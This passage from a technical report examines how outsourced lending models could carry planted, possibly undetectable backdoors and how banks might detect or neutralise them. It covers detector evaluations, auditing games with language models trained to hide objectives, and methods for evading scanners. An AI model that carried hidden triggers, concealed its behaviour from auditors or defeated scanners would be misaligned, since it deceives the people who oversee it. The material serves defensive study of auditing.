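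The third phase checks only a sample, so a company could cheat on a few decisions and escape. If cheating changes the measured gap by $\varepsilon$ and the auditor checks $\nu$ decisions from each group, the chance of catching it is at least

$$1-\left(1-\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\right)^{\nu}$$

With 3,800 decisions from each group, a company that hid one percentage point would escape detection about five times in a billion, and one that hid a quarter of a point would escape less than 1% of the time.

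In tests on five data sets, two of them credit records, answering a query took about a quarter of a second, a delay customers would hardly notice. The first phase took between 10 seconds and three minutes, and the final audit took about 83 minutes on a laptop. Those figures are for logistic regression, a very simple model. For a neural network with 42.5 million parameters, Franzese and colleagues estimate an average of just under ten seconds per customer query.

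Uddin, Orpita and colleagues (2026), in *ZK-SR117*, tried a similar proof on real American mortgage applications from 2022. They proved the parity gap on 32,768 applications in 32 batches, each taking less than four seconds. The result was within 0.3 percentage points of the gap in the full held-out data. But much of their scheme exists only as a design, including full protection against a bank that steers which applications are chosen. They also found that a placeholder code in the data had distorted the gap. A proof guarantees that the bank did the arithmetic correctly, even if the data are flawed.

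The bank could instead run the audit inside secure hardware, whose manufacturer vouches that the agreed program ran unaltered. Uddin and colleagues describe this as currently faster and simpler, but the auditor must trust the manufacturer, and researchers have repeatedly found flaws in such hardware.

### Certificates for models that fail on new cases

A valid proof can still certify a bad model. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) describes how a company that knows the audit data before it commits to a model can prepare training data so that the model behaves well on the audit cases and badly on others from the same population. One of the paper's models was more than 99% accurate on the audit data and less than 30% accurate on new cases. The cryptography can't detect this because the company never switches models. Luck and colleagues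 judged six of nine published schemes at least partly vulnerable.

The remedy is audit data that is independent of both the model and its training data. This means the company must commit to the model before it sees the audit cases, and the auditor must not reuse cases the company has seen. Luck and colleagues prove that under these conditions, a model that passes the audit will have the certified property on new cases from the same population, up to a small error. They judged three schemes resistant, including one by Franzese's group that keeps checking real decisions during deployment.

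A dishonest trainer could also use this attack. Luck and colleagues note that when one company audits a model supplied by another, it typically shows the supplier the audit data. A bank that did so would give its trainer a way to pass the audit without a backdoor. The attack would fail once the bank tested the classifier on applications the trainer had never seen.

All these schemes also rely on the auditor to judge the company honestly. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) points out that earlier remedies treat the company as the adversary and trust the auditor. It instead considers a company that colludes with an auditor.

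### A dishonest trainer and an honest bank

These remedies test whether the deployer reports truthfully, and a bank deceived by its trainer does. It runs the classifier it received on the auditor's cases and reports the results. On clean inputs, the classifier's answers agree with the bank's real decisions and are about as accurate as those of an honestly trained classifier. Hiding the queries makes no difference, because none of them contains a trigger. The activity in the hidden layers also matches the inputs.

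The zero-knowledge proofs have the same limitation. The bank commits to all the weights it received, including any hidden component, so a proof that the audited model is the deployed one certifies the backdoor along with it. Franzese and colleagues allow any training algorithm, as do Segal and colleagues, and both groups present this as an advantage because companies can keep their existing methods. But for a bank that distrusts its trainer, the certificate doesn't cover training, which is the step it is worried about. Only a proof of honest training would address that step directly. The certificate could make matters slightly worse, because a bank that later altered the weights as a precaution would need a new one.

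The scheme by Franzese and colleagues offers some protection because it covers real decisions. The attacker described earlier alters a quarter of the target group's files, so that 15% of the group are wrongly refused. If the attacker does this after applicants have signed their records, the committed model would approve those applications as signed, and these approvals would not match the recorded refusals. A sample of 3,800 from the group would contain about 570 mismatches, so the proof would fail, although the signed records would make it look as if the honest bank had cheated. If a broker alters the forms before applicants sign, the records match, but the 15-point gap still counts towards the total, as it would in any audit of decision records.

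A dishonest bank can therefore give false answers more easily than it can plant a backdoor, but false answers are also easier to expose, since comparing a few dozen of them with real decisions may be enough. If a proof ties the bank to one classifier, the bank can no longer lie about the answers or switch models. A backdoor would then become more useful to the bank itself, provided it could add triggers to applications without making them differ from the applicants' signed records.

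## Whether inspecting the weights can reveal a planted backdoor

An auditor who can read all of a model's weights might find a backdoor that queries would miss. The 2022 proofs that a backdoor can be undetectable apply to such an auditor only for two simple kinds of network, which few organisations would use to make decisions. Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025), in *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, extended the signature-based backdoor to image classifiers, but only auditors limited to queries would miss it.

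Researchers disagree about whether white-box undetectable backdoors are possible in the networks people use in practice. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, say they have proved that such backdoors are possible in ordinary image classifiers. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, dispute an assumption in that proof and offer their own conjecture. Bogdanov and colleagues prove a stronger kind of undetectability for a narrower class of networks.

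| Work | Networks covered | Who cannot detect the backdoor | Main assumption | Tested on images of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choudhary and colleagues | Trained image classifiers with fully connected final layers | Anyone limited to feasible tests (proved) | Sparse PCA is hard, and a noisy copy of the model counts as clean | Objects, house numbers, road signs |
| Eggen and colleagues | Trained image classifiers | Anyone limited to practical tests (conjectured) | The inspector cannot train clean models for comparison | Objects, blood cells, skin lesions, tissue |
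| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks with a frozen random first layer | Anyone, even with unlimited computing power (proved) | Lattice problems are hard, but only for the claim that the key is needed | Clothing |

### A proof for trained image classifiers

Choudhary and colleagues assume an attacker who takes an honestly trained classifier and alters some weights in its final layers. The bank's trainer would have at least that much control. The inspector sees every weight and knows the general method, but doesn't know the trigger or the answer the trigger is meant to produce.

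The proof shows that a detector could be used to solve sparse principal component analysis, or sparse PCA. The task in sparse PCA is to tell whether a few positions in many lists of random numbers vary together slightly more than expected by chance. Nobody knows a feasible way to do this when the effect is weak enough. An efficient method would also solve the planted clique problem, on which the 2022 ReLU construction depends.

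A detector's advantage is the share of backdoored models it flags minus the share of clean models it flags, so 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The 2022 definition requires the advantage to be negligible. Choudhary and colleagues prove only that it shrinks towards zero as the network's layers get wider, and they cannot say how fast. The best known algorithms for sparse PCA are slow, but fast enough to rule out a negligible bound. Eggen and colleagues note that the ReLU construction has the same limitation. The proof therefore gives no figure for a detector's advantage on any particular network, so that has to be estimated from the experiments.

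Choudhary and colleagues tested nine combinations of network and image collection, with ten runs of each. On average, the trigger worked on 61% to 99.6% of images. They report that accuracy on clean images fell by about 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points, although their detailed results range from 0.2 to 9.1.

A loss of that size can itself suggest a backdoor. For one network, ResNet-18, the backdoored models averaged 78.3% accuracy on photographs of objects, while the clean models averaged 86.8% and varied by less than a point between runs. An inspector who knew what accuracy to expect could tell most of the backdoored models from the clean ones by measuring it. That test is feasible, so the theorem, which concerns ever wider layers, offers the attacker little protection for this network at the size tested. The results for the vision transformer, a newer type of network, are more worrying because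 it lost only 0.2 to 1.4 points, which an inspector could easily attribute to chance.

Choudhary and colleagues also tried three published detectors, all of which try to reconstruct a trigger. Neural Cleanse searches for it in the image, FeatureRE in the network's internal features, and UNICORN in both. Adding up the nine combinations gives these totals:

| Detector | Backdoored models flagged (of 90) | Clean models flagged (of 90) | Mean advantage reported |
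|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 30 | 31 | 0.14 |
| FeatureRE | 29 | 28 | 0.01 |
| UNICORN | 28 | 15 | 0.21 |

The overall mean advantage was 0.12, which overstates how well the detectors worked. Choudhary and colleagues ignored the sign of each difference, so a detector that flagged more clean models than backdoored ones still scored above zero. With only ten models of each kind per combination, guessing would score about as well as Neural Cleanse did. If the signs are kept, the mean falls to about 0.05, nearly all of it due to UNICORN. UNICORN had an advantage of 0.5 in two of the nine combinations, but it missed more than two thirds of the backdoored models overall.

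### What counts as a clean model

Proving that a backdoored model's weights look clean requires a description of clean weights. This was easy to give for the 2022 constructions, because their hidden weights are random numbers from a known distribution. Nobody has a comparable description of the weights that ordinary training produces.

Choudhary and colleagues avoid this problem by adding random noise to the honest model's weights and comparing the backdoored model with this noisy version. They argue that the noisy model is clean because it makes the same decisions as the original, provided the original decides nearly all inputs by a comfortable margin. In their tests, the two models agreed on 97.2% to almost 100% of images. A detector that flagged the backdoored model but not the noisy one would solve sparse PCA, and one that flagged both would raise a false alarm about a harmless model.

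Eggen and colleagues object that training would not naturally produce the noisy model. This objection has practical force because, if honest trainers don't add noise to finished weights, a bank could treat signs of noise as evidence of tampering. Such a test would also flag the harmless noisy model, but that would hardly matter if nobody delivered one. The theorem does not rule out this test, but it is unclear whether anyone could build it, since the attacker scales the noise to the natural spread of the weights. Even a bank that had the original model for comparison would learn only that somebody had changed the final layers, and the trainer might have an innocent explanation.

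Eggen and colleagues avoid the artificial comparison. Any network that can tell two classes apart must represent the difference between them internally, and their attacker strengthens one of these differences instead of adding something foreign. They conjecture that no practical test could distinguish the result from ordinary learning, but they don't prove it. A proof would probably require the missing description of trained weights.

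The conjecture also covers only inspectors who cannot train clean models for comparison, for lack of computing power, expertise or data. This is true of the bank, which outsourced the work for those reasons, but not of a regulator or consultancy with its own computers and a copy of the bank's data. The conjecture therefore does not apply to such an inspector, though comparison models would not guarantee detection.

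Eggen and colleagues tested 16 combinations of network, image collection and intended mistake. The trigger worked on 85% to 100% of the relevant images, and Neural Cleanse detected none of the 16 backdoors. They describe the loss of accuracy as minimal, but it reached nine points in one case.

The same triggers often also fooled clean models. In one test, the trigger made a backdoored vision transformer mistake cars for trucks 95% of the time, but it fooled the clean version 91% of the time, so the backdoor added almost nothing to an ordinary adversarial example. In another test, the trigger fooled the backdoored model 89% of the time and never fooled the clean one, so its success depended entirely on the tampering. Where the trigger fools clean models almost as often, Christ and Gunn's objection to the 2022 lattice construction applies here too.

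### A backdoor that makes distant inputs look alike

The construction by Bogdanov and colleagues meets that objection. If lattice problems are hard, nobody without the key can feasibly do what the key holder can. But the construction restricts the network and its inputs. The first layer must consist of random numbers that training never changes, and it must compress the input into a shorter list. The later layers must roughly preserve distances, so that different inputs to them produce different outputs. The network's inputs must be whole numbers within a limited range.

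If the first layer turns $n$ numbers into $m$, the total variation distance between backdoored and honest models is at most about

$$\sqrt{m/n}$$

apart from constants and logarithmic factors. No test of any kind can have an advantage greater than that distance. With 10,000 inputs compressed to 100, the formula gives 0.1. In the clothing network that Bogdanov and colleagues trained as a demonstration, the first layer compressed 784 pixels to 256 numbers, for which the formula gives 0.57. That is too large to promise much secrecy, and they leave the exact figure for later work.

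Separate tests on a single random layer measured how much power the key gives. The key brought the outputs for two different inputs hundreds of millions of times closer together than the best of three other methods could. This is more power than the theorem provides at that size, and the researchers acknowledge that with an effect this strong, the backdoored and honest models are no longer statistically indistinguishable. They think detection may still be infeasible in practice, which would be a computational guarantee like those of 2022, but they have not proved it.

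The theorem does not apply to a classifier that answers yes or no, because such a classifier must give many different applications the same answer and so does not preserve the distances between them. The theorem best fits networks that turn each file into a list of numbers for comparison with other files. A lender might use such a network to check applications against records of known fraud.

If a trainer planted this backdoor in such a network, someone with the key could take an honest person's application and construct a different file for which the network gives nearly the same output. If that file were added to the fraud records, the system would flag the honest applicant, even though the application was unaltered. The key holder could choose victims from a single group. They would need access to the fraud records and a separate false entry for each victim. The key also determines how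 the two files differ, so the false entry might look absurd to a person. Bogdanov and colleagues mention planted false positives in general terms but do not consider lending.

### How firm the hardness assumptions are

These results depend on the assumption that certain problems are infeasible to solve, and AI systems found weaknesses in real cryptography during 2026. Bogdanov and colleagues wrote in July that neural networks had not compromised any standardised cryptographic method and were not expected to, but that prediction quickly became outdated.

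Later that month Anthropic reported, in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), that one of its models, working with a researcher, had found an attack on HAWK, a candidate US standard for digital signatures that resist quantum computers. The attack effectively halved HAWK's key strength. HAWK and the backdoors both rely on lattices, but on different problems. Attacking HAWK means finding the rotation that turns one highly structured lattice into another, whereas the backdoors rest on problems about lattices in general. Halving the strength of a 128-bit key reduces the work of breaking it from about $2^{128}$ steps to $2^{64}$. That is a serious failure for a signature scheme of fixed size, but the work still grows exponentially with the length of the key, so the problem remains infeasible in the theorems' sense.

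On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms, but said that the newer US post-quantum standards were unaffected. The main ones rely on close relatives of the learning-with-errors problem. If the statement is right, it slightly strengthens the case for the lattice assumptions, because the companies presumably tried their strongest models on them too.

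It has little bearing on sparse PCA and planted clique. Everyday cryptography does not depend on either problem, so an attack on internet encryption would not normally affect them, and nobody has had the same commercial or military reason to attack them. Confidence that they are hard comes from decades of failed attempts by statisticians and computer scientists, and the known algorithms already come closer to solving them than lattice algorithms come to solving lattice problems.

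A breakthrough would affect the backdoors differently. An efficient algorithm for sparse PCA could expose the backdoors of Choudhary and colleagues and the one in the 2022 ReLU construction. An efficient algorithm for lattice problems could expose the backdoor in random Fourier features. It could not expose the one that Bogdanov and colleagues designed, because that backdoor's undetectability does not depend on any hard problem, but it would let anyone find the colliding inputs, in honest models as well as backdoored ones, so the trainer would lose the advantage. Anyone who broke a particular signature scheme could forge the signatures that trigger a backdoor built on it. A trainer could avoid this by choosing another scheme, and Ngo and colleagues point out that post-quantum signatures would work.

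### No tests on groups of people

None of the three papers reports results by sex, age, ethnicity or any other demographic group, and most of their images do not show people. The closest case is the skin-lesion collection that Eggen and colleagues used. It derives from the HAM10000 photographs, which Luo and Shu divided by sex, but Eggen and colleagues measured only the type of lesion.

The backdoors are also not designed to distinguish between groups. Choudhary and colleagues' backdoor pushes every triggered image towards the same answer. Eggen and colleagues' backdoor works on images of one class, such as one type of lesion, whoever the patient is. To discriminate, the key holder would have to choose whose inputs to alter, as with the random Fourier features construction.

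If an 8.5-point loss of accuracy on clean inputs fell entirely on one of two equally sized groups, that group's accuracy would drop by 17 points. An ordinary fairness audit would find that drop, but it would find no new gap if the loss fell evenly on both groups. Without results by group, we can't tell which is more likely.

### Hidden behaviour in language models

A lender might also use a language model to read applications or supporting documents. In 2024, Alkis Kalavasis and colleagues extended white-box undetectability to general networks and language models. They used indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that it still does the same job but nobody can tell which of two equivalent programs it came from. This hides the signature check in the scrambled code.

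Such constructions require a lot of resources, and Bogdanov and colleagues describe them as far from practical. They also point out that even the models without a backdoor must contain obfuscated code. A bank could therefore protect itself from this attack by refusing any model with a scrambled component that nobody can explain. Eggen and colleagues mention a construction by Andis Draguns and colleagues that needs fewer resources. Nobody without the key can feasibly set off its backdoor, even with all the weights, though an inspector might still notice that the backdoor is there.

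Most tests on language models involve hidden behaviour without cryptographic protection. In a 2025 auditing game at Anthropic, researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and challenged others to find it. A team with the weights and training data succeeded, while a team that could only query the model did not. This fits Goyal and colleagues' finding that access helps most when the auditor is looking for manipulation. But the game does not show how much the weights alone helped, and a malicious trainer is unlikely to hand over the real training data.

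Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built a larger test with 56 language models. Each was trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret political loyalty, and not to disclose it when asked. An automated investigator did best with tools that used other models to write varied prompts, not with tools that read the weights. Success depended heavily on how the models were trained. Behaviours learned from synthetic documents were easier to find than those learned from demonstrations, and models better trained not to disclose their behaviour were harder still to audit.

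### Scanners for backdoored language models

*Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (Microsoft, 2026) describes the most practical scanner so far. The scanner needs the weights but no knowledge of the trigger, and it uses three signs of a backdoor. The trigger tends to draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and make its output unusually predictable. Backdoored models also tend to reproduce fragments of the data that planted the backdoor, sometimes including the trigger. Finally, an incomplete or garbled trigger often works too, so the scanner doesn't need to find the exact wording.

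Microsoft tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models whose backdoor produced a fixed output and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With only 13 clean models, the true rate of false alarms could still be as high as 20%. Microsoft warns that the scanner is less reliable when the backdoor produces varied output and may miss some types of backdoor altogether.

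A planted loan refusal would be a fixed output, which should suit the scanner, but a group-conditional backdoor would produce it only for the target group's applications. Xue and colleagues found that two older detectors missed most backdoors of this kind, so Microsoft's result of 36 out of 41 may not apply to them.

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, compare the suspect model with a clean one instead. They train the clean model to imitate the suspect's internal activity on ordinary prompts, then look for prompts on which the two still differ. Prompts close to the trigger stand out because the training doesn't include the trigger. One of their test backdoors made a 7-billion-parameter model answer overtly racist prompts with sexist remarks. Their ranking of 518 groups of prompts by how suspicious they looked scored 0.78,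 where 1 is perfect and a random order averages 0.28.

This is the closest any of these detectors has come to group bias, but the backdoor responded to what people wrote rather than who they were. The researchers also made sure the pool contained some prompts close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would. A bank's test applications might contain nothing close to a rare trigger, and a trigger made from a digital signature has no near neighbours.

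Other researchers have tried to find backdoors without running the suspect model on any text. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) compares the suspect model's weights with those of the trusted model it came from and a few clean variants. For all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, the method's top-ranked word fragment, out of tens of thousands, was part of the real trigger.

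In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, Bulut (2026) gave a language model a one-page summary of how each model's weights had changed and a description of what the change was supposed to do. The language model flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and 7 of 320 clean ones. At these rates, if only one delivered model in 100 had a backdoor, about 28% of the flagged models would be backdoored and the rest would be false alarms.

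Bulut also tested backdoors planted through LoRA, which adds a small set of weights called an adapter, and the reviewer found none of the 48. When it instead read a summary of what the models produced on six example tasks, it found 41 of those 48, and 46 of the 47 others. So access to the weights was useful here mainly because it let the bank run the model and compare it with the original. Bulut's models were tiny, with 270 million parameters in the main tests. Khilar cites research in which a method for detecting poisoned adapters was perfect on models with 1.5 billion parameters but scored 0.65 at 7 billion, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing.

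### Backdoors that a model learns and backdoors that someone writes

These successes do not contradict the proofs, because the attackers planted their backdoors in different ways. Khilar describes an argument by Kaneko about attackers who can only tamper with training data, and so must teach the model to recognise the trigger from examples. If a model could learn to recognise valid signatures that way, the cryptography would already have failed. So such an attacker cannot teach a model a cryptographic trigger, and an inspector with the weights can reconstruct any trigger the model did learn.

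This argument does not apply to the cryptographic constructions, because their attacker sets the weights directly. Whoever trains a bank's model can do that, but an outsider who slips false records into the bank's data cannot. Scanning the weights is therefore most useful against outsiders, including those who have deceived an honest trainer.

Even without cryptography, a trainer who knows which scanner the bank uses has a large advantage. When Khilar's attacker trained the model to avoid the signal that the method relies on, the method recovered no triggers. The backdoor still worked every time, and accuracy on clean inputs did not change. Haselhorst and colleagues had a better result, because an attacker who knew their method could not suppress the signal without weakening the backdoor. But they tested only one natural strategy, and a trainer with full control of the weights could try many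 others before delivering the model.

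## Whether a backdoor can be disabled without being found

A bank may be able to disable a backdoor in its classifier without knowing whether one is there. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing one's hands, which removes germs whether or not anyone can see them, and credits the analogy to Zamir. The bank can supervise the training, alter the finished classifier or change how it uses the classifier's outputs, but most of these measures work only under conditions that a real bank may not meet.

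### Proving that training was honest

The most direct protection is to make the trainer prove that it ran an agreed algorithm on agreed data. A valid proof rules out the signature-based backdoor, because an honest run would never add a signature check to the network. The trainer could still plant the backdoor in random Fourier features, which needs only tampered random numbers.

Goldwasser and colleagues suggested three remedies in 2022. The bank can supply the random numbers, the trainer can prove that it drew them properly, or several servers can generate them together by coin-flipping. For each flip, every server picks a random bit and makes a cryptographic commitment to it. Once all have committed, they reveal their bits, and the result is 0 if the sum is even and 1 if it is odd. One honest server is enough to make the result random, because the others had to commit before they saw its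 bit.

Every random choice in training has to come from the certified numbers, usually including the starting weights and the order of the training data. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) selects each batch of training data using a seed taken from the previous block of a blockchain. The trainer cannot predict the seed, and a verifier can use it to reproduce the run exactly.

Even a perfect proof covers only what the two sides agreed. Alam and Saalmann (2026) point out in *Backdoors in ML*, lecture notes from an MIT course, that cryptography cannot stop a participant from supplying false data. A bank that hires a trainer for its expertise will probably also let it design the network and the training procedure, and could end up certifying a procedure with the tampering built in. The 2022 paper calls this case considerably harder and leaves it for future work. A proof also does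 nothing about weaknesses that honest training produces, such as the one Christ and Gunn noticed in random Fourier features.

### How large a model the proofs can cover

According to the OpenAI Forum summary of her 2024 talk, Shafi Goldwasser favoured verification during training over audits afterwards, but acknowledged that the cryptography is hard to apply to large models. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, explains that training is much harder to prove than a single decision because it is long, often random and far more complex, and because each step depends on the state left by the previous one.

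Most early proofs of training covered simple models such as logistic regression and decision trees, according to *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025). It cites one system that took 16.7 seconds to prove a computation that ran in 1.5 seconds on a small image network. Proofs for larger networks take far longer. For Kaizen, a 2024 system tested on an image network called VGG-11, *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports a proving time of about 15 minutes per training step, while *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) reports 22 minutes for a batch of only 16 inputs. Even at 15 minutes per step, proving a run of 10,000 steps would take more than three months.

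Recent systems handle larger models by proving only part of the training. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) covers only the training of the small set of weights in a LoRA adapter. Each step takes 17 to 31 seconds to prove, depending on the adapter's size, so 10,000 steps would take two to four days. Checking the final proof takes under a fifth of a second. But the proof doesn't cover the training of the base model, which could already contain a backdoor.

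Liang and colleagues reach 13 billion parameters, the largest model in any of this work, by proving how the finished model performs instead of how it was trained. The trainer commits to the finished weights, the auditor then chooses test cases, and the trainer proves how the committed model performs on them. The main operations take 131 seconds to prove at that size. The auditor can ask for the difference in performance between two groups, but the proof covers only the delivered model, and a backdoored model would pass as easily as one without a backdoor.

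The training itself has been checked for models with up to 2 billion parameters. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) trained a model of that size while recording a short fingerprint of the weights at every step. Their system replays a random sample of the steps to see whether each produces the recorded result. This adds at most 19% to the training time. The verifier knows the full starting state, so a bank that chose that state itself could rule out tampering with the initial weights.

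Spot checks are better at catching sustained tampering than a single change. If replay were the only safeguard and the system replayed 1% of steps, a trainer who tampered with 500 steps would escape less than 1% of the time, but one who tampered with a single step would escape 99% of the time. One step might be enough, since a trainer can write a signature check directly into the weights. The bank would therefore need a high rate of replay, or an agreed network design with no room for such a check. Liu and Sharma's practical version also relies on disguised software that runs on the trainer's own machines. They assume that the trainer cannot forge or alter its behaviour, which is a weaker foundation than a proof based on a hard mathematical problem.

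A third party could instead repeat the whole training run, as *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* proposes. Different chips can give slightly different results for the same calculation, so the method has to control those differences before a mismatch can count as evidence of cheating. Repeating the run also roughly doubles the computing bill, and the bank must trust the third party.

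### Averaging over noisy copies

The bank can also change the inputs instead of the classifier. In randomised smoothing, it makes many copies of each application, adds random noise to every copy and averages the classifier's answers. If a trigger works only when certain details are exactly right, the noise will spoil it in most of the copies.

Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 what this achieves for a model that gives each application a score between $-1$ and $1$. Let $\tilde h$ be the delivered model, which may have a backdoor, and let $\bar h(x)$ be its average score over copies of $x$ in which every entry has received normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. Then for any two applications $x$ and $x'$,

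$$|\bar h(x)-\bar h(x')| \le \frac{e\sqrt{2}}{\sigma}\,\lVert x-x'\rVert$$

where $e \approx 2.718$. This holds whatever the trainer has done to the model. The second part of the theorem limits the cost. If an application has $k$ entries and the true score changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, then

$$\mathrm{err}(\bar h) \le \mathrm{err}(\tilde h) + 2L\sigma\sqrt{k}$$

where err is the average difference from the true score. This part assumes that applications are spread evenly over some region, which real ones are not. The bank can simply smooth the model and measure the accuracy that remains, because the protection does not depend on that assumption.

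Suppose an application has 100 entries, the trigger moves it a distance of 1 and the bank sets $\sigma=10$. The trigger changes the average score by at most 0.38, so it cannot lower an average score of 0.5 below 0.12. If the threshold is zero, that applicant still gets the loan. With $L=0.001$, the average error rises by at most 0.2. An average over 1,000 copies is within 0.1 of the average over infinitely many about 99% of the time.

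A trainer that expected this defence could design a trigger that moves the application a distance of 5. The limit on the change in the model's output would then rise to 1.92, almost the whole width of the scale, so the theorem would no longer protect the applicant. The bank could restore the original protection with $\sigma=50$, but the average error might then rise by as much as 1, which could make the model useless. The bank therefore needs to know roughly how far the trigger moves an application. A trainer that learns $\sigma$ first can design a trigger that moves it further. Goldwasser and colleagues note that error-correcting codes, which let a message survive some corruption, can also make the signature-based backdoor tolerate noise.

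For a yes-or-no classifier, the bank takes the most common answer among the noisy copies. Alam and Saalmann give a 2019 theorem by Jeremy Cohen and colleagues, which guarantees that the answer stays the same for every application within a distance

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

Here $p$ is the share of noisy copies that receive the most common answer, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. If 90% of copies agree, $R$ is about $1.3\sigma$, but if only 60% agree, it is about $0.25\sigma$. More noise means a larger $\sigma$ but usually less agreement, so past some point adding noise weakens the protection.

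A larger $\sigma$ does not help if the trainer has corrupted the model's answers for all inputs near an application. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues imagine a tax authority that buys a fraud-detection model secretly trained to flag the filings of people on a blacklist. If the trainer also makes the model flag everything close to those filings, the noisy copies will all be flagged too. Overall accuracy hardly changes because few filings are affected. Adding noise also fails against a natural trigger such as a branch code, unless the noise happens to change the code.

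### Who loses accuracy

The theorem limits only the average error over all applicants, so smoothing used to defend against planted discrimination could itself discriminate against a small group. If smoothing adds 0.02 to the average error and all of the increase falls on a group that makes up 5% of applicants, that group's error rises by 0.4.

This could easily happen to a small group with an unusual financial profile. Suppose its creditworthy members all fall within a narrow range on some measure, such as length of credit history, and the classifier correctly refuses everyone on either side. If the range is as wide as $\sigma$, only 38% of the noisy copies of an application in the middle stay inside it, so the smoothed classifier refuses even that applicant, whom the original correctly approved. If the range were six times as wide, smoothing would cause almost none of the group's creditworthy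 members to be refused. The bank can check for this by comparing each group's accuracy before and after smoothing, though small samples limit this check as they do any other audit.

### Further training

A backdoor can survive a little further training on the bank's own data, which would be much cheaper than training a new classifier. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a trainer can rewrite any network so that gradient descent, the standard training method, leaves it unchanged.

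The construction puts three copies of the network side by side and adds an output unit that takes their majority vote. A small change to any single weight can affect the answer of at most one copy, so the other two still determine the output. Gradient descent adjusts each weight according to how much the output changes when that weight changes slightly. Here the output never changes, so gradient descent adjusts nothing, however long the bank runs it and whatever goal the bank chooses. The rewritten network gives the same answers as the original, but it is roughly three times as large and has one extra layer.

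This construction is poorly disguised. If a bank trained the network on new data and none of the weights changed, it would know something was odd, and anyone who read the weights would find three identical copies. The bank could then delete two of the copies and the voting unit, and train the third.

The signature-based backdoor is harder to remove because it usually survives further training without any such rewriting. The component that checks for a valid signature outputs zero on every ordinary application. With common types of unit, that output stays at zero when the component's weights change slightly, so further training adjusts the rest of the network but not the check. The bank could try pruning units that never respond to ordinary inputs, but a trainer could probably make those units help process ordinary applications too. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether their white-box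 undetectable backdoors can survive further training.

Experiments show that whether a backdoor survives further training depends on whether the attacker planned for it. In Luo and Shu's tests, further training largely removed two older group-conditional backdoors, but not the one designed to survive it. Further training is therefore worth trying in case the attacker didn't plan for it, but a bank that sees no harm afterwards still can't tell whether the attacker did.

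### Removing a backdoor without looking for it

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues take a different approach that can protect even the people on a secret blacklist. It builds on random self-reduction, an old idea in computer science. Suppose a calculator adds and subtracts correctly except on a random 15% of sums, and nobody knows which. To find $x+y$, a user picks a random number $r$, has the calculator work out $x+r$ and $y-r$, and then has it add the two results. All three steps are right about 61% of the time. If the user repeats this 101 times with fresh random numbers and takes the most common answer, the chance of a wrong result is about 1%, even if $x+y$ is one of the sums the calculator always gets wrong.

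The same method works on a model if the quantity it predicts has a simple enough structure. Suppose the bank's model predicts the expected loss on a loan in dollars, and the true figure is close to a linear function of the application's entries. To get a prediction for one applicant, the bank picks two random points on a straight line through that applicant's file, chosen so that each point alone looks like a random application. The model is accurate on nearly all random applications, so both predictions are probably accurate. If the model predicts \$400 at a distance of 8 from the applicant's file and \$350 at a distance of 10, extending the line through those values back to the file gives \$600 for the applicant. The bank repeats this with other pairs of points and takes the median.

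The bank never relies on the model's output for the applicant's own file, so a corrupted area around that file does no damage. If someone with the key has changed a few digits, the result is close to the correct prediction for the changed file. Under a linear rule, that prediction differs only slightly from the correct one for the original file. The method doesn't need the weights or new training data, and the number of queries does not grow with the number of entries in an application.

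Cleaning is guaranteed to produce essentially the same predictions from every sufficiently accurate model, so a malicious trainer's choice among such models has almost no influence on any applicant's prediction. The bank can easily check the model's accuracy on applications with known outcomes. It mostly has to assume that the true function has the required structure, but the trainer has no control over that structure. If the true function reflects past discrimination, the cleaned predictions will too.

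The main drawback is that errors grow. In the example, a mistake of \$1 in each of the two predictions can become a mistake of \$9 in the result. For an application with $k$ entries, the basic theorem requires the delivered model to be about $20k$ times as accurate as the result it guarantees. With five entries, guaranteeing a result within \$100 requires a model that is within \$1 on almost all ordinary applications. Actual losses on loans would also have to lie that close to a linear function, which is hardly plausible. A second version makes errors grow less if the noise in the outcomes is harmless, and prevents the trainer from pushing the average prediction up or down.

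Polynomials, which allow curves and interactions between entries, need more points on each line, and errors can grow much faster. For a polynomial of degree $d$, the growth factor is on the order of $(kd^2)^d$. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove that some growth of this kind is unavoidable.

For yes-or-no decisions based on yes-or-no entries, one method builds a whole new classifier. It queries the delivered model to learn which combinations of entries affect the decision, then uses trusted data to work out how much each combination matters. The delivered model contributes only the list of combinations, and all accurate models lead to the same list. The method works for functions in which every combination that matters at all has a substantial effect, including shallow decision trees. But for trees that ask up to four questions about 16 entries, the theorem allows the delivered model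 to be wrong about only one application in 9,216, and no lender can predict repayment that accurately.

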